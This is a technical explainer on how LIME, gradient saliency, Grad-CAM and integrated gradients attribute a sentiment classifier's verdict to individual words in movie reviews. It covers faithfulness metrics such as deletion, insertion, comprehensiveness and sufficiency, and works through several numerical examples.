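# LIME, Grad-CAM and gradient saliency as explanations of sentiment classifiers on movie reviews

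## Movie reviews, sentiment classifiers and the meaning of a faithful explanation

Sentiment classification sorts texts by the opinion they express, usually into positive and negative. Film reviews have been standard test material for more than twenty years, partly because reviewers attach a numerical rating, which supplies the correct label without extra work. Most sentiment classifiers today are neural networks. The basic version of BERT, a widely used one, has about 110 million adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why it classified a particular review as positive.

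Attribution methods give each word of the review an attribution score, which measures how much the word mattered to the classifier's output. LIME deletes random sets of words, runs the classifier on what is left and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. Gradient saliency takes the derivative of the output with respect to the numbers that represent each word. Grad-CAM, which comes from image recognition, combines the patterns detected inside the network, weighted by their gradients. Such methods often give different scores for the same classifier and text. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a single tweet, for which different methods produced varying and sometimes contradictory scores. Anyone who wants to rely on the scores therefore needs to know which method describes the classifier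 best, and that depends on the classifier, the reviews and what "best" means.

### From a review to a probability

A classifier cannot compute with words directly, so it first cuts the review into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each one. An embedding is a vector of perhaps 300 numbers. Further layers of the network combine these vectors into a single summary of the review, and the last layer turns the summary into a number z. For a two-way decision, the sigmoid function converts z into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so z = 0 gives 0.50 and z = 2.94 gives 0.95. Some networks instead compute one number per class and use the softmax function to convert them into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts the weights in the layers until the probabilities fit the labels of the training reviews.

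Embeddings encode how people use a word, which is different from the sentiment it expresses. In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, Kim (2014) found that the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good" in vectors trained on 100 billion words of news text, presumably because the two words fit into the same sentences. After further training on sentiment labels, the nearest neighbour became "terrible". Much of a classifier's information about sentiment thus comes from training on reviews, and two classifiers with the same starting vectors can end up treating the same word differently.

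The convolutional network (CNN) is the simpler of the two main types in the comparisons. Its input is a table with one row per word. *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) points out that this table can be treated like an image, which is why a method made for images can work on it. A filter slides down the table, covering a window of h neighbouring words at a time. At position i it computes c_i = f(w · x_{i:i+h−1} + b), where x_{i:i+h−1} is the joined embeddings of the words in the window, w and b are learned weights and f is a simple non-linear function. A review of n words gives n − h + 1 such values, which form a feature map showing how strongly the filter responded at each position. Pooling then reduces each feature map to one number. The CNN that Jahromi, Muddamsetty and colleagues (2024) trained on film reviews in *SIDU-TXT* has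 300-number embeddings, 128 filters with five-word windows, average pooling, a layer of 64 units and a single sigmoid output. The CNN of Atanasova and colleagues has windows of two, three and four words and keeps only the maximum of each feature map. The choice of pooling matters for explanations because under max pooling only one window affects the output through each filter, whereas under average pooling every window contributes a little.

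BERT is a transformer, a type of network in which every token can influence every other one from the first layer on. Each layer recomputes a token's vector as a weighted mixture of the vectors of all tokens, with weights that depend on the text. A negation can therefore change the vector for "good", as in "not good at all", even when several words separate the two. The version that Atanasova and colleagues use has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, with one linear layer on top that produces the class scores. BERT is pre-trained on large amounts of general text, and a few rounds of training on labelled reviews are enough to adapt it. It accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, and many film reviews are longer. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, handles longer reviews by encoding the overflow as if it were a new text and passing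 all the resulting vectors to an LSTM, a second network that processes them in order.

For a review of n words, an attribution method returns n scores, one for each word. Some methods give signed scores, which are positive if the word pushed the classifier towards the predicted class and negative if it pushed the other way. Others give only a size. The methods also use different scales, so a score of 0.3 from one cannot be compared with a score of 0.3 from another. Researchers can compare how the methods rank the words, and most of the tests below use only these rankings. Even using a ranking means assuming that the classifier's decision divides into contributions from separate words. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this the linearity assumption and do not endorse it. The assumption is doubtful for a phrase like "not good", where neither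 word alone accounts for the negative verdict and any way of dividing the credit between them is partly a convention.

### Two datasets called "IMDB"

Two collections of reviews from the Internet Movie Database go by the name "IMDB" in this literature, and they are easy to confuse.

Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) introduced the larger one in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*. According to its documentation, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, it holds 50,000 labelled reviews, half for training and half for testing, with equal numbers of positive and negative ones, plus another 50,000 without labels. Reviews that gave the film at most 4 points out of 10 count as negative, and those that gave at least 7 count as positive. No film has more than 30 reviews or appears in both the training and test sets, so a classifier gains little from memorising titles or character names. The dataset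 does not mark which words justify a label.

The smaller one, usually called Movie Reviews, has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, written before 2002 by 312 authors. It is distinguished by its human rationales, the words and phrases that an annotator highlighted as the reason for the label. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, added them to reviews that other researchers had collected. Atanasova and colleagues count an average of 834.9 tokens per review in their test portion, of which annotators marked 56.18, or just under 7 per cent. DeYoung and colleagues report an average of 774 tokens over the whole collection. Atanasova and colleagues introduce the set as "Movie Reviews" but label it "IMDB" in their tables of results, so a reader who goes straight to the tables may well mistake it for the set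 of 50,000 reviews.

The human rationales are an imperfect standard because they are incomplete and vary between annotators. One of the three researchers marked 1,800 of the reviews alone, highlighting an average of 8.55 passages per review. Under the guidelines, annotators did not need to mark everything and could skim sections such as plot summaries. In a side study on 150 reviews, the least thorough of four annotators highlighted about 5 passages per review and the most thorough more than 11. Depending on the pair, between 40 and 80 per cent of one annotator's passages overlapped with something the other had marked. On a few reviews, two annotators highlighted some of the same words in support of opposite labels, for instance in a sentence that granted a film "numerous flaws" before saying that it all comes together. DeYoung and colleagues later paid annotators to mark all the evidence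 in some of the reviews. These annotators marked 19.10 per cent of the text in the 50 reviews for which a figure is given, compared with 9.35 per cent in the original training portion. A method can therefore lose points for highlighting a valid sentiment word that the original annotator did not mark.

A result on one collection does not carry over to the other, even for the same attribution method. An explanation concerns a particular trained classifier, and training on 25,000 reviews produces a different classifier from training on the 1,399 or 1,600 in the smaller set. Length also matters, because ranking 835 tokens leaves far more room for error than ranking those in a short paragraph. An average review in the smaller set does not fit into BERT's window, so some of the text may never reach the classifier or may reach it in separate chunks. The smaller set also leaves only about 200 reviews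 for testing, which makes differences between methods less certain. Only the smaller set allows a comparison with human rationales, unless researchers collect their own annotations for the larger one. Both sets are biased towards clear verdicts because they leave out reviews with middling ratings. Zaidan and colleagues note that most of their reviews still combine praise, criticism and plain description, and that a mostly critical review sometimes ends in a recommendation.

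### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. For attribution scores on film reviews, faithfulness means that the high-scoring words are the ones the classifier used, and plausibility means that they are the ones a person would point to.

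Suppose a classifier is given this invented review: "A wonderful film, shot in black and white." Its training reviews of black-and-white films were mostly about classics and mostly enthusiastic, so it learned to treat "black and white" as a sign of praise. It gives the review a probability of 0.93 of being positive. Without "wonderful" the probability is still 0.91, but without "black and white" it drops to 0.58. A method that highlights "black and white" therefore explains this classifier correctly, even though almost any reader would be more satisfied with one that highlights "wonderful". The correct explanation is also far more useful, because it shows that the classifier is likely to fail on a scathing review of a black-and-white film. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, make the same point about images. A network may recognise cows by the grass around them, and a test that rewards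 agreement with a human outline of the cow would then give the correct explanation a lower score.

Human judgement therefore cannot measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also warn against measuring faithfulness by whether explanations help people at a task. Their example is a fake explanation system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection to how the classifier works. The example is extreme, but it seems to show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful at all.

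Plausibility is still worth measuring, as long as it is not called faithfulness. Researchers usually go down a method's ranking of words and calculate, at each point, what share of the words so far the annotators marked (precision) and what share of all marked words have appeared (recall). The area under the precision-recall curve summarises the agreement in one number. On reviews where annotators marked 7 per cent of the tokens, a random ranking scores about 0.07, so values that look low may be well above chance.

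Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as binary. Any summary of a large network in a few hundred numbers loses information, so there is always an input on which the summary fails. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input, and suggest that a method might be faithful enough for the sentiment of movie reviews but not for question answering. Comparing LIME, Grad-CAM and gradient saliency requires this graded sense of faithfulness.

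### Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Most faithfulness tests build on the idea that removing the words a classifier relied on should change its output. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two such scores for images, deletion and insertion, and Jahromi and colleagues adapted them to text. To compute the deletion score, one removes the words of a review one at a time, highest-scored first, and records the probability of the originally predicted class after each step. The score is the area under the curve of these probabilities plotted against the fraction of words removed. If the ranking is good, the decisive words go early, so the curve drops at once and the area is small. The insertion score starts from an empty review and adds words in the same order, so a good ranking makes the probability rise early and the area is large.

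A classifier assigns the invented review "This film was truly wonderful" a 0.95 probability of being positive. With no words, it returns 0.50. Ranking A orders the words as wonderful, truly, was, film, this. Ranking B orders them as this, film, was, wonderful, truly.

| Words removed | Text left under ranking A | Probability | Text left under ranking B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | this film was truly wonderful | 0.95 | this film was truly wonderful | 0.95 |
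| 1 | this film was truly | 0.55 | film was truly wonderful | 0.94 |
| 2 | this film was | 0.50 | was truly wonderful | 0.90 |
| 3 | this film | 0.50 | truly wonderful | 0.85 |
| 4 | this | 0.50 | truly | 0.55 |
| 5 | (nothing) | 0.50 | (nothing) | 0.50 |

Each step removes a fifth of the review. If the points are joined with straight lines, the area is the sum of the probabilities, with the first and last at half weight, multiplied by 0.2. For ranking A this is 0.2 × (0.475 + 0.55 + 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.25) = 0.555. For ranking B it is 0.2 × (0.475 + 0.94 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.55 + 0.25) = 0.793. Ranking A has the lower deletion score, so it is more faithful by this test.

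For insertion, suppose the classifier also returns 0.80 for "wonderful" alone and 0.90 for "this film was wonderful". Adding words in the order of ranking A then gives 0.50, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.94 and 0.95, with an area of 0.843. In the order of ranking B, the probability stays at 0.50 for the first three words before rising to 0.90 and 0.95, and the area is 0.625. Both deletion and insertion favour ranking A here, but they can disagree because deletion starts with the complete review and insertion with a blank, so they test different regions of the input space. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) notes that, for images, insertion favours explanations that spread their scores widely, since these add useful secondary evidence sooner.

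The size of a deletion area depends on the classifier and on how words are removed. If the classifier returned 0.20 for an empty review, both areas would probably be lower, though neither ranking would be any better. Jahromi and colleagues replace a word's embedding with zeros and keep its place in the review, whereas other researchers cut the word out or replace it with a neutral mask token. Deletion scores can therefore be compared between methods only when the classifier, the reviews and the way of removing words are the same.

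Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung and colleagues define in *ERASER*, apply the same idea to a selection of words instead of a whole curve. Let m(x) be the probability of the predicted class for the review x, and let r be the words that the explanation selects. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the classifier's predicted probability drops when the selected words are removed. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because it means the selected words alone nearly reproduce the original probability. With two selected words, ranking A in the example picks "wonderful" and "truly", which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 and a sufficiency of 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10. Ranking B picks "this" and "film", which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 and a sufficiency of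 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. Both measures can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness means that removing the selected words raised the probability.

Attribution methods score tokens but don't select them, so researchers must choose how many top-scored tokens to use. *ERASER* offers two options. One is to take as many as human annotators marked on average in the dataset. The other is to repeat the calculation for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and average the results. In a review of 774 tokens, these selections range from about 8 tokens to 387. DeYoung and colleagues also compute both measures for random rankings, averaged over ten runs, as a baseline for judging whether a method does better than chance.

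Redundancy limits all four measures. If a reviewer calls a film wonderful in the first line and superb in the last, removing either word may barely change the probability, although the classifier uses both. A slow drop can therefore come from repetition, which is common in long reviews, rather than from a bad ranking. The measures also require the classifier to process texts with words missing, unlike anything in its training data. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) avoids complete removal of tokens because this measures faithfulness inaccurately.

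## How LIME scores the words of a review

LIME is a perturbation-based method. It changes the input, runs the classifier again and infers from the changed outputs how much each word mattered. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) as a way to explain the predictions of any classifier, whatever its internal design. The name stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The central idea, locality, is that a linear model may be able to imitate the classifier on texts similar to one particular review, even if it cannot do so on all texts. LIME fits such a model, with one coefficient per word, and uses the coefficients as attribution scores.

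### From deleted words to coefficients

The steps below follow the default settings of the software package Ribeiro published for LIME. For the invented review "Wonderful cast, but overlong", LIME first lists the distinct words, of which there are d = 4. The list ignores word order and includes a repeated word only once. LIME then makes 4,999 altered copies of the review. For each copy, it draws a number s from 1 to d, with every value equally likely, picks s words from the list at random and deletes all their occurrences. Punctuation stays in place. LIME adds the intact review, and the classifier returns a probability for each of the 5,000 texts.

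Suppose the classifier follows a very simple rule. It starts at 0.50, adds 0.40 if "wonderful" is in the text and subtracts 0.20 if "overlong" is. Some of the texts then look like this:

| Words deleted | Text left | Probability of "positive" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | wonderful cast, but overlong | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| but | wonderful cast, overlong | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| overlong | wonderful cast, but | 0.90 | 0.87 |
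| wonderful, but | cast, overlong | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| cast, overlong | wonderful, but | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| wonderful, cast, but | overlong | 0.30 | 0.14 |

The weights make a copy count for less the more words it has lost. LIME represents the intact review as a vector of d ones and each copy as the same vector with zeros in place of the deleted words, and it measures the cosine distance between the two. For a copy that lacks s of the d words, the distance D and the weight π are

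D = 1 − √(1 − s/d)

π = exp(−D² / (2ν²))

The bandwidth ν controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Its default value is 0.25, which appears as 25 in the LIME package's documentation because the code multiplies all distances by 100. Distance depends only on the number of missing words, so deleting "but" moves a copy as far from the original as deleting "wonderful".

The last step is a weighted linear regression. Let y_i be the classifier's output for text i, and let z_ij be 1 if word j is still in that text and 0 if it is gone. LIME looks for the intercept β₀ and the coefficients β₁ to β_d that minimise

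Σ_i π_i (y_i − β₀ − Σ_j β_j z_ij)² + λ Σ_j β_j²

The second term penalises large coefficients, which makes this a ridge regression. With the default λ = 1 and 5,000 texts, the penalty has very little effect. In the example, an intercept of 0.50 and coefficients of 0.40 for "wonderful", −0.20 for "overlong" and 0 for the other two words reproduce every probability, so LIME returns almost exactly these scores.

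The scores are signed and measured in units of probability, which makes them easy to read. In an example from an introduction included with the package, a random forest assigns a newsgroup post to the topic of atheism with a probability of 0.57. Two words from the post's header, "Host" and "NNTP", have scores of 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both should therefore lower the probability to about 0.31, and the forest's actual output is close to that.

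Neural networks do not follow additive rules, so the coefficients only approximate their behavior across thousands of copies of the review with words removed. The package also returns R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the linear model reproduces. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of this kind, since a classifier that is highly non-linear even near the review may have no faithful linear explanation. A low R² is a clear warning that the explanation may be unfaithful, but a high R² is weaker evidence that it is faithful, because it shows only that the linear model fits texts with missing words.

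By default, the LIME package reports only ten words. That suits readers, but a deletion or insertion score requires a ranking of every word in the review. Researchers computing these scores have to raise the limit or decide how to handle the words LIME left out.

### How local the explanation is

LIME draws the number of deletions uniformly, so the average copy has lost about half of its distinct words, and only about one copy in ten has lost less than a tenth. The weights only partly correct for this, as the table shows for the default bandwidth and a narrower one.

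| Share of distinct words deleted | Weight at ν = 0.25 | Weight at ν = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 25% | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.00 |

At the default setting, a copy with half its words missing gets half the weight of the intact review. For a long review, the weighted average copy lacks about 30 per cent of its words, and copies missing more than a tenth of their words carry roughly four fifths of the total weight. The explanation is therefore only loosely "local". Most of the texts that shape it are fragments that no reviewer would write, and many of them remove the context that gave a word its meaning.

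A narrower bandwidth brings the explanation closer to the actual review, but it can also reverse the sign of a word's score. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, plotted the score of the word "came" in one text against the bandwidth. The score was negative at about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, so moderately narrowing the bandwidth from its default changes whether the word counts for or against the prediction. Both scores may be right for their own neighbourhoods, since a word can lower the classifier's output for a nearly complete text and raise it for a fragment. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and find the default unsatisfactory in many respects. The documentation of ELI5, a library with its own version of LIME, also warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can produce opposite explanations. The problem does not affect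 every word or classifier. For a small decision tree, the order of the scores stayed the same when Mardaoui and Garreau changed the bandwidth from 0.05 to 0.35.

### The values behind the random samples

Two runs of LIME on the same review return somewhat different scores because each run deletes words at random. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the scores approach fixed values as the number of samples grows, and they derived a formula for these values. They analysed the default package without the step that selects ten words. They also assumed that the classifier takes as input the TF-IDF value of each word, which is the word's frequency in the text multiplied by a measure of its rarity in the collection.

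The full formula is unwieldy. If the bandwidth is so large that all copies count equally, and the review has many distinct words, it simplifies to approximately

β_j ≈ 3 × (A_j − average of A_k over all words k)

where A_j is the classifier's average output on the copies that still contain word j. In plain terms, a word gets a high score if the classifier's output tends to be higher when that word survives than when other words do. Consider a classifier that returns 1 if "wonderful" is present and 0 if it is not. Its average output on copies that keep "wonderful" is 1. On copies that keep some other given word it is about 2/3, because a copy that has kept one word has probably lost fewer than average and still contains "wonderful" two times out of three. The difference is 1/3, and multiplying by 3 gives "wonderful" a score of 1. All the other words get a score near 0, as they should.

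A LIME score is the average effect of a word across versions of the review that range from nearly complete to nearly empty. It can differ considerably from the effect of deleting only that word from the full review.

The scores are also linear in the classifier, so if a model's output is the sum of two simpler functions, its LIME scores are the sums of the scores for those functions. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that one can therefore understand the explanation of a random forest through the explanations of its trees. For a neural network, the property holds as far as the last layer's output z, but the sigmoid function that turns z into a probability is not linear, so LIME scores for the probability are not simply sums of contributions from the parts of the network.

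LIME can give credit to redundant words, even when removing either one alone would not change the classifier's output. Suppose a classifier returns 0.95 if a review contains "wonderful" or "superb" and 0.50 if it contains neither, and the review contains both. A method that removed one word at a time would give both words a score of zero. The classifier's output is 0.50 + 0.45 × (a + b − ab), where a is 1 if "wonderful" is present and 0 if not, and b is the same for "superb". Because LIME's scores are linear in the classifier's output, we can apply the formulas to each term and add the results. This gives each word a score of about 0.16 at the default bandwidth, provided the review has many other words. LIME detects the redundant evidence because many of its copies of the review contain only one of the two words, which is an advantage of the wide neighbourhood on long film reviews.

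For a linear classifier that uses TF-IDF values, a word's LIME score is about 1.36 times its contribution to the classifier's output, which is its coefficient times its TF-IDF value in the review. The constant is the same for every word, so it does not affect the ranking. It arises because TF-IDF vectors are scaled to length one, so when LIME deletes some words, the values of the remaining ones rise. A given word's value is larger by a factor of about √(3/2), or 1.22, in copies that keep the word, and by about √(4/3), or 1.15, in copies that keep both that word and a second one. The formula combines these factors as 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15, which is about 1.36. The derivation assumes a very large bandwidth, but the formula matched Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments at the default of 0.25. At 0.05 it overestimated the size of the scores.

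Experiments on other simple classifiers also favour LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, limiting each model to at most ten words per review so that the relevant words were known. LIME's explanations contained more than 90 per cent of these words on average. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, used reviews from three collections, including IMDB, and found that LIME reliably identified the words on which small rule-based and logistic classifiers depended. All of these classifiers base their decisions on which words are present and ignore word order, so the results leave open how well LIME describes a CNN or BERT.

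### What changes in a long review

The number of samples the convergence proof requires grows with the ninth power of d, the number of distinct words, so doubling d multiplies the requirement by more than 500. It also grows with e^(10/ν²), which at the default bandwidth is e^160, or about 10^69, so no feasible run meets the requirement even for a review of five words. The bound is clearly far too pessimistic, as Mardaoui and Garreau suspect. With 5,000 samples, their formulas predicted the scores about as well for a restaurant review with 52 distinct words as for one with 29, although d⁹ is nearly 200 times larger for the first. With only 50 samples, the scores varied wildly.

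Those tests stop at 52 distinct words, but a film review of 800 tokens may well have 400. By a rough calculation, if the linear model typically misses the classifier's output by 0.10, the random error of each score is about 0.004 with 5,000 samples and the default weights. If the review's words together raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.95, each of the 400 contributes about 0.001 on average (0.45/400). A strong sentiment word with a score of 0.03 would stand out clearly from the noise, but the order of most of the remaining words would be largely random. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. LIME's top ten words in a long review are therefore much more trustworthy than the rest of its ranking, which matters for tests that use the whole ranking.

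Long reviews cause a further problem for classifiers that read a limited number of tokens. If a BERT classifier reads only the first 512 tokens, the end of a long review does not affect the original prediction. But when LIME deletes half of the words, much of the ending moves into the part that BERT reads, so words that did not affect the original prediction can receive nonzero scores.

Long reviews also repeat words more often, and by default LIME gives every occurrence of a word the same score. A "good" that describes a character in the plot summary therefore gets the same score as a "good" that describes the film in the last line. An alternative setting scores each position separately and replaces deleted words with a placeholder, "UNKWORDZ". The LIME documentation recommends this setting only for classifiers that use word order. CNNs and BERT both do, so the default is arguably the wrong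 choice for most of the classifiers in the comparisons. However, the alternative requires LIME to estimate more scores, one for each word in the review instead of one for each distinct word.

Other software departs further from the original package. By default, ferret, a library for explaining transformers, masks tokens instead of deleting words, and it uses at most 5,000 samples. Interpreto uses 100 samples and changes each word with a probability of one half. In a review of 200 words, nearly all of its samples have between 40 and 60 per cent of the words changed, so hardly any are near-complete texts. Captum uses 50 samples by default. With 50 or 100 samples and several hundred words, the regression has fewer data points than unknowns, so the data alone cannot determine the scores. A comparison that reports results for "LIME" may therefore be testing a different algorithm from the one described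 here, and the number of samples and the way of removing words are worth checking first.

### Access and cost

LIME needs only a function that takes texts and returns a probability for each class. It does not need the classifier's weights, its derivatives or the type of model, so it can explain a classifier that a company runs on its own servers and offers through an API, an interface that accepts text and returns only the output. Customers of such a service cannot compute gradient saliency or Grad-CAM, which require derivatives from inside the network. For them, the practical concern is whether LIME is faithful enough to be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues also allow for a classifier that returns only a label, coded as 1 or 0. This gives the regression less information, since the label of a clearly positive review may stay the same through many deletions.

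LIME has to query the classifier many times. Its running time is roughly the number of samples multiplied by the classifier's time per prediction, and does not depend on the size of the training set. For a random forest with 1,000 trees, Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than 3 seconds on a laptop to process 5,000 samples. Explaining one prediction of Inception, a large image network, took them about ten minutes. Lopardo and Garreau measured an average of 0.73 seconds per IMDB review for LIME with a logistic classifier. Anchors, a method that searches for a small set of words that is enough to secure the prediction, took 33.87 seconds on the same task.

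The expense matters more when the classifier is a large network behind a paid API. Test reviews in the smaller movie collection average 835 tokens, and LIME's copies are about half as long as the original, so explaining one review takes 5,000 calls and about 2 million tokens. Explaining 200 test reviews takes a million calls. The copies do not depend on one another, so a user can send them in large batches, which saves time but not tokens. Using 500 samples instead of 5,000 would cut the bill by 90 per cent but roughly triple the random error of each score.

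## How gradient saliency and Grad-CAM score the same words

Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM calculate derivatives, which measure how the output would respond to very small changes in the numbers inside the network, whereas LIME changes the review itself. The derivatives come from backpropagation, which is also used to train the network. It starts at the output and applies the chain rule layer by layer, so a single backward pass gives the derivatives for every word. Gradient saliency uses the derivatives at the embeddings, and Grad-CAM uses those at a later layer, usually the last convolutional one.

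### From a vector to one number per word

The derivative of the output with respect to a word's embedding is a vector with as many entries as the embedding. A review of 800 words with 300-number embeddings thus has 240,000 derivatives. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) points out that the separate dimensions of an embedding have no readable meaning, so the vector has to become a single number. If e is the embedding of a word, g is the gradient at that word and d is the number of dimensions, the three common reductions are

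mean = (1/d) Σ_k g_k

L2 norm = √(Σ_k g_k²)

gradient times input = Σ_k g_k e_k

They can rank the same words in completely different orders, as in this invented example with three-number embeddings.

| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Mean | L2 norm | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | (0.5, −1.0, 0.2) | (0.4, −0.3, −0.1) | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| film | (0.1, 0.0, −0.1) | (0.5, −0.4, 0.3) | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
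| overlong | (−0.6, 0.5, 0.4) | (0.4, −0.2, 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.46 | −0.30 |

The L2 norm of the gradient measures sensitivity, which is how fast the output changes when the embedding moves slightly in the direction that changes the output most. The norm is never negative, so it cannot separate praise from criticism. "Film" ranks first because the output is very sensitive at that position, even though the word adds almost nothing to the output. Gradient times input is signed, and it gives "wonderful" and "overlong" opposite signs.

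The mean also has a sign, but the sign isn't useful because it indicates whether the output would rise if every number in the embedding grew by the same amount, and no change of wording has that effect. Some researchers remove the sign by averaging absolute values. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) does this and calls the result the "mean", whereas Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, average the raw values. Two results for the "mean gradient" may therefore come from different methods.

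Similar disagreements occur with real classifiers. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a sentence from a film review in which the word "eastwood" has the highest score by the L2 norm and the lowest by gradient times input and by LIME. In an example from Lopardo and colleagues, all the methods they compare give "questionable" a large score, but only LIME and gradient times input mark it as negative.

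*Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014) derives an interpretation of gradient times input from how a network can look up embeddings. The network multiplies its embedding table by a vector with a 1 for the chosen word and a 0 for every other word. The derivative of the output with respect to that 1 is the dot product of the gradient and the word's embedding, so the score is a linear estimate of how much the output would fall if the embedding were set to zero. Jahromi and colleagues' deletion test removes words by setting their embeddings to zero, so gradient times input estimates the effect of removing each word on its own. The estimate can be poor, because a derivative describes only small changes and setting an embedding to zero is a large one.

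Denil and colleagues tested the idea on the large IMDB collection. They trained a CNN that first summarises each sentence and then the whole review, and ranked sentences by the absolute size of this derivative. They then tested the selected sentences on a separate naive Bayes classifier, a simple model based on word counts. It classified 83.04 per cent of reviews correctly from the full text, 82.84 per cent from only the top fifth of the sentences, and 73.20 per cent from a random fifth. The gradient ranking clearly picked out sentences that express the verdict, but the test does not establish that the CNN relied on them, because a different classifier made the predictions.

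Researchers must also choose whether to differentiate the probability p or the logit z. For a classifier with one sigmoid output, the derivative of p equals the derivative of z multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 at p = 0.95 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. This factor is the same for every word, so it shrinks the scores without changing their order. With two softmax outputs, the derivative of a probability also depends on the other class's logit, so the order can change. Bastings and colleagues count six versions of gradient saliency from this choice and three reductions alone.

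### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient measures only how the classifier's output responds to very small changes in its input. If the output has levelled off, which is called saturation, the gradient is near zero however much the words contributed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 its derivative is zero, although the input accounts for the entire rise. Multiplying the gradient by the input also gives zero, since 2 × 0 = 0.

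Saturation in the final sigmoid affects all words equally, but saturation inside the network can silence some words and spare others. Long film reviews are probably prone to it because they repeat their verdict. A network could implement the earlier example of redundant evidence, in which either "wonderful" or "superb" is enough for a probability of 0.95, as

p = 0.50 + 0.45 × min(1, a + b)

where a and b measure the evidence from the two words and equal 1 when the words are intact. If both are present, a + b = 2, and a small change in either has no effect. Gradient saliency and gradient times input give both words zero, while LIME gives each about 0.16.

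Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, addresses the problem by collecting gradients along a path. It starts from a baseline, usually a review whose embeddings are all zero, and scales the embeddings up gradually to their actual values. If x is the review, x′ the baseline and x_i one number in an embedding, the score is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt

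and a word's score is the sum over its embedding. If a and b grow together from 0 to 1 in the example, the derivative is 0.45 during the first half of the path and 0 during the second. Each word gets 0.225, and the two scores add up to 0.45, the full difference between 0.95 and 0.50. This property, completeness, holds for any differentiable network. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the path comes within 5 per cent of it.

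The method has its own weakness, since halving a review's embeddings produces an input that matches no text. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the zero baseline is not a valid text, but argue that it works because training leaves unimportant words with embeddings close to zero. They also object that LIME's samples may all stay in the flat region. This seems a minor problem for text at the default settings, since LIME deletes about half of the words in an average copy.

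### Gradients in directions no review takes

Large gradients can also mislead. Melamed and Caruana (2023), in *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, studied an LSTM trained on IMDB reviews. They cut or padded each review to 500 words and represented each word with 64 numbers, so each review is a point in 32,000 dimensions. About 6,000 dimensions capture practically all the variation among the reviews, partly because of the padding. Training does little to change the network's response in the remaining directions, so the gradient there stays close to its random starting values. This leftover gradient is provably large in simple two-layer networks. It points in adversarial directions, in which a tiny change that looks like noise can reverse the classifier's decision.

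The L2 norm of a word's gradient may reflect the network's random starting weights more than anything it learned about sentiment. In one negative review of a Steven Seagal film, the ten words with the largest norms were neutral, even in context. Melamed and Caruana trained more copies of the network from different starting weights. They discarded words with very large norms and ranked the rest by how closely their gradients agreed across the copies. The new selection included "poor story" and "impossible plot".

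The improvement is in how plausible the explanation looks to a reader, but a classifier may well rely on words that look neutral, and its sensitivity in adversarial directions is real. The stronger objection to the L2 norm is that replacing one word with another does not move a review in those directions, so the sensitivity has little to do with how the classifier labels an actual review. The proposed remedy is also less faithful to any single network, because agreement across several networks describes what they have in common instead of what one of them did. The published evidence on film reviews is a single example, and the proof does not cover LSTMs. LIME did not do much better on that review. It marked "plot" and "acting" as negative and picked some of the same words that had the largest norms.

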